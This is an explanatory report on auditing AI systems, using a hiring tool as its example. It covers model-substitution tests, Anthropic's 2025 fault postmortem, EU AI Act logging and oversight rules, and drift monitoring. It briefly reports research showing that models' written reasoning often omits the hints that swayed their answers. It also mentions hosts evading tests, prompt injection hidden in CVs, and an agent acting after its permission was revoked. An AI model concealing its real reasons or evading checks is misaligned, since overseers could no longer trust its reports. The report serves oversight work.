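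The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary, honest services. When a substitute model supplied a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, with long answers from the developer's own platform, it almost never detected the previous release of the same model. Services running a heavily compressed model passed when answers were short. The test also flagged a service that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These alarms correctly indicated a different configuration, but the model itself had not changed.

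Chauvin and colleagues used a cheaper method to look for changes. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose files are public, and users might expect such models to be more stable. The researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one.

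This method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, or show that the first model it observed was the audited one. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only text, not probabilities, and demonstrates it on 131 services.

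A dishonest host can try to defeat any of these tests by recognising the test queries and sending only those to the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this risk. Testing may also breach a contract, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or could be read as banning it.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The company had not intended to change the models, and their names stayed the same.

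| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Began 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made unsuitable words likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) |
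| Compiler bug | New code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug that could discard the likeliest one | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Began in late August; reversed on 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the fault much worse, and at the peak, during one hour on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many messages misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

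An average over all requests would have hidden most of this. To find out whether a particular user got a degraded answer, an auditor would need a record of which server handled each request and how engineers had configured it that day.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and tried changes on small groups of users first. It says the tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company had no clear way to connect them to recent changes and did not immediately suspect the traffic change made that day. A deployment record that staff could search by date and platform might have helped them find the cause sooner.

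The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check them. The account also gives two dates for the code behind the compiler bug, 25 August and 26 August, which shows why auditors ask for original records. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the matter as resolved on 17 September, although the postmortem describes the routing fix as still being rolled out to Amazon's service.

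### A supplier updates a hosted model without notice

If the software company rents its language model from a supplier, the tool can change without the software company doing anything. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found amount to about one every 14 months for each hosted model. The rate ranged from zero across 19 models at OpenAI to more than two a year at the host Fireworks. Their method ignored small shifts, so the true number may be higher.

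The software company can pin a model snapshot, log the identifier returned with each reply, and run the same set of applications through the model every day to look for changes. The daily test is useful because the identifier only shows which version the supplier says is running. If the contract also requires the supplier to announce changes, the auditor can compare those notices with the test results.

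Pinning a version works only as long as the supplier keeps that snapshot available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. An auditor who arrives later may be unable to run the old version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends automated monitoring for such configuration changes between full audits.

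### Several variants are live at once

Companies often try a new version on a fraction of users before giving it to everyone. If the software company sent 10% of the employer's applications to a trial version for two weeks, about 150 applicants would go through it. The deployment record would show that two versions were live, but not which one screened a given applicant, so the log entry for each application has to include the version.

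Without a record of which version handled each request, the auditor can only give the probability that a particular version did. The accuracy figure for those two weeks would also combine both versions' results, and the average could hide a serious fault in the trial version. The same problem arises when one model runs on several kinds of hardware, as Claude does.

### A system that learns in use

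Some systems adjust themselves after every correction, so they have no releases to list. If the job-application tool learned from each recruiter's reversal, its configuration on 9 June would depend on every reversal up to that day. The company could save a copy of the model at fixed intervals and record each correction in order. An auditor could then start from the last copy saved before 9 June and replay the corrections made between then and that day, although the result may not match the original exactly. A tool with a fixed model can raise the same difficulty if it looks up past decisions in a growing database. The company then needs dated copies of the database.

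*RADE*'s measure compares each version with the one before, so it can miss small changes that add up. If twelve monthly updates each change 1% of recommendations, up to 12% could end up different from those of the version the company originally tested. The company should therefore also compare each new version with that original. For a system that learns in use, the EU's exemption depends on the provider having foreseen every permissible change. Ferrario doubts that a provider can realistically do this, especially for systems that generate text.

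## Logs of individual decisions and their human review

Once an auditor knows which version of the job-application tool was running on 11 June, they need to find out what it did with a particular application that day and whether a recruiter really checked the result. The evidence for both is usually in a log, where each entry records one event in the system's operation.

### Events, entries and triggers

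CEN's draft logging standard defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, or an expected change that does not happen. If a recruiter should have reviewed a rejection by Friday and nobody did, the missed review is an event that a well-designed log would record. Much software records only what does happen, so the log alone may not reveal an omission.

The draft standard from ISO/IEC lists the typical components of a log entry: the time, the part of the system that produced the entry, a code for the type of event, the content, and sometimes a severity level. Software writes most entries, but people can also create them, for instance when a recruiter overrules the tool and types in a reason.

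A trigger is a condition that makes the system write a log entry, such as a CV file failing to open or the tool finishing a recommendation. If the software company chose only the first trigger, the log would have no entry for a wrong rejection that the tool processed without a technical fault.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these events must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

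For a hiring tool, the article does not list the fields to log or explicitly require an entry for every application. Read literally, it also requires only that the tool be able to record events. An auditor should therefore check whether logging was switched on and for which events.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months in most cases. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control. If the hiring tool runs on the software company's servers, the employer may control very few of the logs.

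Records of human review may also fall outside this duty. Suppose recruiters confirm rejections in the employer's separate personnel software. It is doubtful whether those confirmations count as logs "automatically generated by" the hiring tool, although they may be the only evidence that anyone reviewed the rejections. An employer that wants to prove its reviews took place should keep the confirmations anyway.

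The European Union's amending regulation of 2026 did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26, but it lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 12 and 14 to AI in regulated products if the product laws already provide equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this affects. The hiring tool is high-risk because of its use, so it cannot qualify for this exception.

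### Two draft standards

Two standards contain the practical detail, but both were still unfinished when their drafters last reported on them. The European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, and connects it to the Act. A harmonised standard is a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a system that meets one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements.

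*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so neither logging standard had been published as a harmonised standard by then. The planned European publication dates are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970. ISO may release its international edition sooner, but the German standards body DIN still lists the German version of the ISO/IEC text as a project. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

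### What ISO/IEC 24970 would have companies log

The 2025 draft of the international standard groups triggers by where they come from:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. A CV with hidden instructions to the tool would be a possible attack.
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of bias, drift, or inputs outside the range that the system was built for, such as a CV in a language nobody tested.
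- **Human oversight:** interventions by people, such as a recruiter reversing a rejection.

Of the draft's logging triggers, the outcome of a user's request matters most for individual decisions, because it could produce an entry for every recommendation. But the draft lets providers choose which events to log based on their assessment of risk, so a provider could argue that logging a sample of recommendations is enough. According to the draft's introduction, logging can also slow a system down and adds complexity.

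*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, summarises the draft as calling for log entries to record errors (code, message, severity, impact and system state), how the system handled them (retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery), and context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The summary does not distinguish required fields from recommended ones.

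Most of these fields concern malfunctions. They would help an engineer find out why the tool crashed, but they would not reveal that it wrongly gave a good applicant a low score, because that mistake produces no error code. To audit decisions, auditors also need the log to contain the inputs, outputs and decisions, which the draft mentions elsewhere as things a log *can* include.

The draft would also have providers document how they chose the events to log, how accurate the timestamps are, and what happens when the log's storage fills up. An auditor should ask for this documentation early because, if the software overwrites the oldest entries when space runs out, the log could show no entries for March even though the system was in use that month.

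### What prEN 18229-1 adds

The European draft requires the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the harm it could do, including whether that harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs long enough for people to discover the harm and trace its cause.

Harm in this draft includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person affected knows about it. A discriminatory rejection therefore counts even if the applicant never suspects discrimination. It is debatable whether this harm is irreversible, but once someone else has filled the job, the employer can rarely offer it to the rejected applicant.

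Providers would have to log events that help people analyse hazardous situations, detect possible substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and support the deployer's own monitoring. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. This is sensible, because developers often discover what they need only once a system is running, but it means that the log's contents may change during the year. If the software company began recording reading times in August, the auditor needs a dated history of the logging rules to know that their absence in June is not suspicious.

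### Stricter rules for remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a watchlist. For these systems, Article 12 does set minimum contents. The log must be able to show:

- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
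- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight, adds that at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The European draft standard has a separate clause for each of the four items in the log.

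With this minimum, an auditor can count false alarms, because the log contains the face image that produced each match. The auditor cannot count the people on the watchlist whom the system missed, because the minimum does not include images that produced no match. Privacy is a good reason to leave those out, since keeping them would mean storing the face of everyone who walked through the station. An auditor who needs the miss rate has to run a test with volunteers.

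### A log entry for one rejected application

A useful log for the hiring tool would record much more than the law requires. The table shows what it could contain for an application that arrived on 11 June, the day after the update. The software would probably store the recommendation and the review as two entries with the same application number.

| Field | Content | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
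| Application number | A-11204 | Whose application was it, and which other records concern it? |
| Time of recommendation | 11 June, 10:42:07, UTC+2 | When did the tool screen it? |
| Source | Scoring server 3 | Which machine wrote the entry? |
| Configuration | Release 1.1, May model snapshot, second version of the instructions, age filter on, serving software 4.3 | Which version ran, and with which settings? |
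| Input | Link to a stored copy of the text that the model received | What information did the tool have? |
| Score and threshold | 54 out of 100; threshold 60 | Why did the tool recommend rejection, and how close was it? |
| Recommendation | Reject | What did the tool recommend? |
| Explanation | "Little recent experience" | What reason did the tool give the recruiter? |
| Errors | None | Did the software report a fault? |
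| Reviewer | Recruiter 7 | Who reviewed the recommendation? |
| Screen contents | Score, explanation and first page of the application | What did the recruiter see? |
| Review opened and closed | 14:05:10 and 14:06:25 | How long did the review take? |
| Decision and reason | Confirmed; "no forklift licence" | What did the recruiter decide, and why? |

An auditor needs the input, the screen contents and the reviewer's reason together, because some mistakes can't be found from any one of them. For example, a recruiter might spend 75 seconds on an application and reject it for lack of a forklift licence, a reason that did not come from the tool. The time spent and the independent reason both suggest a good review. But if the stored copy lists the licence on the second page and the recruiter saw only the first, the rejection was a mistake, probably caused by the design of the screen.

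### The same entry with fields missing

| Missing field | What the auditor can no longer tell | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Application number | Whether anybody reviewed this particular rejection | Usually none |
| Configuration | Which release screened an application on the day of an update | The deployment record, on other days |
| Input | Whether the forklift licence reached the model | The applicant's own copy, though the tool may have altered or cut the text |
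| Threshold | Why a score of 54 led to rejection | The employer's settings history |
| Screen contents | Whether the recruiter could have seen the licence | An archived copy of June's review software |
| Time the review was opened | How long the recruiter spent | None, though gaps between decisions give a rough idea |
| Reason | Whether the recruiter had a ground for agreeing | An interview, if the recruiter remembers |

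Some gaps in the log are easy to fill, while others are permanent. The application number is the most important field for an auditor of human review. Without it, the log might show 30,000 rejections and 30,000 reviews even if recruiters had reviewed a thousand rejections twice and another thousand not at all.

Even a missing time zone can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the hiring tool records local time, two hours ahead of UTC, and the review software records UTC. A recruiter who reviews an application one hour after the tool's recommendation will appear to have reviewed it an hour before. The ISO/IEC draft therefore calls for a way to determine the time zone when the timestamp omits it.

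The log should also cover the 10,000 applications a year that the tool does not recommend rejecting. An auditor with only the rejections can count how many rejected applicants were over 50, but can't work out whether applicants over 50 were more likely to be rejected.

### Can a complete log still fail to support a legal finding?

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a company may have logged everything Article 12 requires, and protected the log against tampering, yet still be unable to show from the log that a person could have intervened.

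A record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about a particular event only if the answer depends on something in the record. For a legal question, Janssen says, the record must connect each event to the relevant legal category, for example by labelling data as protected. It must also contain the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from or whether a permission was still valid when somebody used it.

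Janssen applies this to a bare log, which shows that an action took place, when, and whether the system permitted it:

| Legal question | What the bare log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Labels for the type of data and the boundary it crossed |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had authority, and how long they had to use it |
| Did information from a restricted source reach someone who should not have it? | A trail from the source to the message |
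| Was delegated authority valid at the time of use? | Its scope, and when it was granted and withdrawn |

The entry for application A-11204 is far more detailed than a bare log, but it still doesn't show whether recruiter 7 could have stopped the rejection. It records a confirmation at 14:06, but not whether the recruiter was allowed to reverse the recommendation. Perhaps the software let only the head of recruitment overrule scores below 55. The entry also omits the time of the rejection email. If the employer's software sent it at 14:00, the recruiter confirmed the rejection six minutes after the email went out.

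Two more fields, the recruiter's permissions at that moment and the time the email was sent, would settle the question. If the recruiter had been able to reverse rejections since 1 March and the email went out at 18:00, the recruiter had almost four hours to intervene. These fields take little effort to record, but someone had to anticipate the question before June.

Part of Janssen's argument is true by definition, since nobody can read from a record what is not in it. One objection is that auditors rarely rely on a single log, and the employer's access settings and mail server could supply both missing facts. This makes the problem less severe but does not refute the argument, which requires the information to be present in some equivalent form. The auditor should write down the legal question first, then check whether the records together contain the information needed to answer it.

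The criterion is only a minimum. A record can meet it and still be incomplete or falsely labelled, for example if the software marks every opened file as "reviewed". The criterion also does not apply to questions about patterns, such as whether the tool is fair. Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts answer the same questions. The first panel would see only a log, the second would also see where the information came from, and the third would see both of these and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations between events, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

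### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent chooses its own steps and acts through tools, such as a search engine or an email account. Suppose that in September the software company adds an agent to check applicants' licences. The agent reads the application and passes the licence check to a second agent, which searches a public register. An applicant named Müller has a valid licence, but the second agent searches for "Muller" and finds nothing.

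If the log contained only "licence check: failed", the auditor would blame the applicant. To find the real cause, the auditor needs an entry for each tool call that records the exact search and reply. The ISO/IEC draft lists this kind of material, such as communication between a system's components and its use of external data, among its possible sources.

Each entry should also point to the step that led to it, so that an auditor can trace a rejection email back through the failed search to the original instruction. Without these links, a log of thousands of tool calls may show everything the agents did but little about which action caused which. Janssen predicts that adding more unlinked entries brings diminishing returns.

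The log also needs to show who granted each permission, what it covered, when it passed from one agent to the other and when the employer withdrew it. Suppose the second agent receives a digital access pass at 8:55 that lasts an hour, and at 9:00 the employer withdraws the agents' right to send rejection emails. If the second agent sends a rejection at 9:04, the mail server still accepts the pass and logs the action as permitted. Without these records, the auditor couldn't tell that the employer had already withdrawn permission.

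Actions that are each permitted can break a rule in combination. Janssen describes two agents at a financial firm, one with access to confidential information about a deal and the other allowed to write to the trading desk. Reading the file and sending a message are both allowed, but a breach occurs if information from the file reaches the traders. In recruitment, one agent might read applicants' requests for disability adjustments in order to arrange interviews, while another writes the summaries that recruiters use. To show that health information stayed out of the summaries, the employer needs a record of what information went into each one. That record can be incomplete when an agent paraphrases a document or an employee retypes something from another screen.

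### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and a log may include it. This reasoning is another output of the model and may leave out what influenced the decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some of which contained a hint at an answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the rates for current ones may differ.

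Logged reasoning that points to a problem is more useful to an auditor than reasoning that appears innocent. If the reasoning for a hiring decision includes "the applicant is probably over 55, so may not stay long", the auditor has a strong lead. If it mentions only skills, age may still have influenced the decision.

An auditor can better test whether a detail affected a score by changing only that detail than by reading the model's written reasoning. For example, the auditor can take the stored input, remove the graduation year that reveals the applicant's age, and run both versions several times on the same configuration, since scores can vary between runs. If the average score rises from 54 to 63, the year probably mattered, whatever the reasoning contained. The written reasoning is still useful because it can show which facts the model picked up from a document. If recruiters could read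 it, it is also a record of what they saw.

### Human review in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

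Employers cannot avoid these duties just because a recruiter makes the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 even when a person takes part in the decision.

Most of Article 14 of the AI Act is fairly easy to audit. An auditor can check that a button for reversing a rejection exists and that recruiters have permission to press it. Awareness of automation bias is harder to audit. A training certificate shows that a recruiter once heard about the problem, but not whether the recruiter was paying attention when reviewing a particular application months later. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of writing this psychological concept into the Act.

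### What a 98% confirmation rate can mean

Suppose recruiters confirm 98% of the tool's 30,000 rejections and reverse the other 600. The employer presents this as proof that the tool is nearly always right, but it could equally mean that recruiters hardly look at the applications before confirming the rejections.

If recruiters reverse only rejections that are really wrong, then:

reversal rate = tool's error rate × recruiters' detection rate

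With a reversal rate of 2%, the log of confirmations is the same whether the tool is wrong in 2% of its rejections and recruiters catch every error, or it is wrong in 10% and they catch a fifth of the errors. In the second situation 2,400 applicants with a good case lose out, compared with none in the first.

Human reviewers can agree with an AI tool at a high rate even when the tool is badly biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or one with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases. They were volunteers in an experiment rather than recruiters answerable to an employer, so the figure may be different in real hiring.

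### Records that separate good tools from inattentive reviewers

**What the reviewer saw.** A recruiter who saw only a score and the word "reject" could have done little to check the recommendation. The order matters too, because a recruiter who reads the recommendation before the application may look for reasons to agree with it. The employer could hide the recommendation for a random sample of applications until the recruiter has made a decision. If recruiters reject a much smaller share of these applications than of those where they can see the recommendation, it is influencing them.

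Short review times are more informative than long ones. If recruiters typically spend four seconds on a two-page CV, they are almost certainly not reading it, whereas a 20-minute review might mean that the recruiter read carefully or took a break. The auditor should look at review times by recruiter and time of day as well as the average, and check whether the software lets a recruiter confirm a whole page of rejections with one click.

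**Reasons.** An auditor can check a recruiter's reason, such as "no forklift licence", against the application. Reasons add little if most of them are the default option in a menu or repeat the tool's own explanation. Reasons for reversals are especially useful because they show where the tool goes wrong. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, and using patterns of disagreement to inform monitoring and training. If most of the 600 reversals concern career breaks, the software company knows it needs to fix how the tool assesses those breaks.

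Auditors can use these records to identify a careless review, but not to prove that a review was careful. A conscientious recruiter may spend two minutes on an application, write a specific reason and still miss the error, as recruiter 7 did.

### A test with known errors

Planting mistakes gives the most direct evidence of whether recruiters catch them. The employer prepares 50 fictitious applications from people who clearly meet the requirements, marks them as rejected by the tool and mixes them into the recruiters' normal work. If recruiters reverse 20 of the 50 rejections, their detection rate is 40%.

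The detection rate helps interpret the 98%. Dividing the 2% reversal rate by the 40% detection rate gives an error rate of 5%, or 1,500 wrongful recommendations a year. Recruiters reversed 600 of them, so about 900 applicants lost out. This estimate is rough because the detection rate comes from only 50 test cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, so between roughly 500 and 1,600 applicants may have lost out.

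The test is easy to spoil. If all 50 applications arrive on one morning, recruiters will notice and read more carefully than usual. Two a day for five weeks would be hard to spot among the 120 or so rejections they review each working day. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. A surgeon rejected for a surgeon's job is too easy to catch, and would make the recruiters look better at finding errors than they are.

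The employer should plant some correct rejections too. A recruiter who reversed every rejection would catch all 50 errors, and the employer could detect the problem only from the correct rejections. They also test the formula's assumption that every reversal is justified. If a third of the 600 reversals were mistakes, recruiters caught only 400 real errors, and the estimate falls to 1,000 wrongful recommendations, 600 of them uncorrected.

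A test with planted applications counts as evidence only if the employer records the applications, the correct answer for each, the dates and the recruiters' decisions, and then removes the fictitious cases from its ordinary statistics. The test doesn't identify the real applicants who were wrongly rejected. To find them, someone has to reread the rejections that recruiters confirmed, starting with those confirmed in a few seconds.

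## Monitoring plans and monitoring results

The test with planted errors showed that recruiters catch about 40% of the hiring tool's mistakes. The log doesn't show whether the employer found that rate acceptable or acted on it. To find out, an auditor needs a monitoring record, which contains a measurement of the system over a period, a threshold set beforehand, a judgement on the result, and the action that followed.

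Monitoring requires someone to analyse the logs, for example by counting how many rejections recruiters reversed in July. Some companies keep a monthly report with an accuracy figure but delete the log entries behind it, so an auditor can't recalculate the figure. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) counts both monitoring outputs and logs as audit evidence.

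### From plan to correction

Suppose the software company is worried about how the tool treats people returning from career breaks. An auditor would follow the matter through five links:

| Link | Record | What it means if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 20 February: each month, measure how often recruiters reverse rejections of these applicants; alert above 5% | The company may have chosen the threshold to fit the result |
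| Measurement | July: 18 reversals in 200 rejections, or 9% | The plan was only an intention |
| Alert | 1 August: automatic message to the product manager | The company had the figure, but perhaps nobody noticed it |
| Decision | 4 August: the manager blames the new instructions and orders a fix | The auditor can't tell a considered decision to do nothing from neglect |
| Correction | 18 August: release 1.2; in September, 4 reversals in 190 rejections, or 2% | The company knew about the fault and may have left it |

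A break early in the chain leaves the auditor uninformed about the tool, but a break near the end is usually worse for the company because its own records prove that it knew of the problem.

Even a complete chain needs checking. The fall from 9% to 2% could mean that the fix worked or that recruiters had stopped looking, so the company should repeat the planted-error test. Similarly, a year without alerts could mean that the tool worked well, that the threshold was too loose, or that someone switched the alert off. The auditor can test the alert by feeding the monitoring software old data that should trigger it.

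### Article 72 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance, in proportion to the technology and its risks. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, logging and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police and other law-enforcement deployers don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

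The provider must base its monitoring on a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Makers of products that already have a monitoring plan under certain EU product laws may add the AI elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions may do the same for some high-risk systems.

The 2026 amendments made the format of the plan more flexible. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding act with a template and a list of required elements, but now it must adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the old and new wording together. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, describes the template as voluntary. A provider must still have a plan, but an auditor can't treat a missing template element as a breach of the law in itself.

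The start date of Article 72 is less clear. The amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* reports that the article has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I. It is unclear what that monitoring would check, because the Chapter III requirements do not apply to those products until August 2028. The hiring tool raises the same difficulty until 2 December 2027. Before then, the company's own plan is a more reliable criterion for an auditor to use.

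### What providers can use until the template arrives

Providers of AI systems can work from EN 18286, a quality management standard whose publication CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The public draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), contains a detailed clause on monitoring, though the final text may differ. Under the draft, monitoring runs from the system's release until nobody uses it. The provider has to track whether its safeguards work, using feedback from inside and outside the company, including from people the system affects. If the provider can't detect faults without the deployer's help, its instructions for use must include suitable monitoring requirements where these are needed to reduce risk. In the hiring tool's instructions, the provider might ask the employer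 to report reversals every month.

The draft also has the provider define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. For the hiring tool, a breach could be:

- one rejection email that went out without a review
- more than five complaints about the same fault in a month
- a gradual fall in accuracy over a quarter.

The provider may also set tolerances for accepting results beyond the threshold. An auditor should read these closely, since a generous tolerance can make a strict threshold ineffective. After a breach, the provider has to find out how far the problem extends, look for its cause, correct it and review whether the correction worked. It also has to keep records of the fault, the actions and their results.

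The draft lets the provider choose the numbers. A provider could follow every step and still set its alert at a 40% error rate, so the auditor has to judge the threshold as well as the procedure.

### Six kinds of monitoring

The NIST review by Rao and colleagues divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are for the hiring tool.

| Category | Question | Possible measurement |
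|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of sampled rejections that experts consider wrong |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours out of service; applications left unprocessed |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Share of planted errors that recruiters catch |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | CVs with hidden instructions that changed a score |
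| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Share of rejections with a recorded review |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether many employers' copies of the tool reject the same people |

The review draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025. It reports more than 250 participants in total, but its counts for the three workshops add up to 216. The hosts took notes instead of recording the discussions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The review is a good catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how common each difficulty is.

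Several of the gaps would affect an audit directly. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. If the software company never measured reversals in its first months, the auditor has nothing to compare July's 9% with. Participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. Others found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", that is, how an alert leads to a decision.

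Participants also had trouble logging across distributed infrastructure. If one of three servers sends no data, a monthly figure may cover only two-thirds of applications, so an auditor should compare the number of cases measured with the number in the employer's files. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results. Another warned that users answer pop-up surveys only when they are unhappy, which makes a low satisfaction score hard to interpret.

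The workshop participants did not agree on how often to measure. If the software company checks the tool on one day each quarter, a fault that lasts six weeks can begin and end between two checks.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. For example, more beginners may apply, the tool may start giving lower scores, or a skill that used to predict good work may stop predicting it.

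Banks have long checked for drift in the models that predict whether a borrower will repay. The most widely used measure is the population stability index, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. An analyst divides the population into bands and compares each band's share in use (*a*) with its share in testing (*e*):

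index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the software company applies the index to applicants' years of work experience, comparing July's applications with the 5,000 in the test.

| Experience | Test share (e) | Live share (a) | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| 2 to 5 years | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
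| 6 to 10 years | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Over 10 years | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |

The products add up to about 0.14. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product can be negative, and a rise in one band never cancels a fall in another.

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. July's index of 0.14 therefore means a small change.

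### Why the customary thresholds are weak

The thresholds for the Population Stability Index are conventions, and authors disagree on them. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that analysts use these thresholds without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

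Sample size is the main problem. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) found that fixed thresholds signal a need for a new model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. The employer using the hiring tool receives about 3,300 applications a month. By a rough calculation, if nothing had changed since the test, chance alone would push the index above 0.004 in only about one month in 20. For a branch office with 50 applications a month, the equivalent limit is about 0.16. An index of 0.14 is therefore clear evidence of a change across the whole employer but could easily be due to chance at the branch.

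An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although hardly anyone would care about the difference.

Past data is of limited help in choosing a better threshold. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that the reference data defines what "no drift" looks like, so it contains no examples of drift to calibrate against. A threshold chosen after drift has occurred comes too late to be of much use. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes setting the threshold before collecting any data, at the point where the shift would begin to compromise the decisions that depend on the scores.

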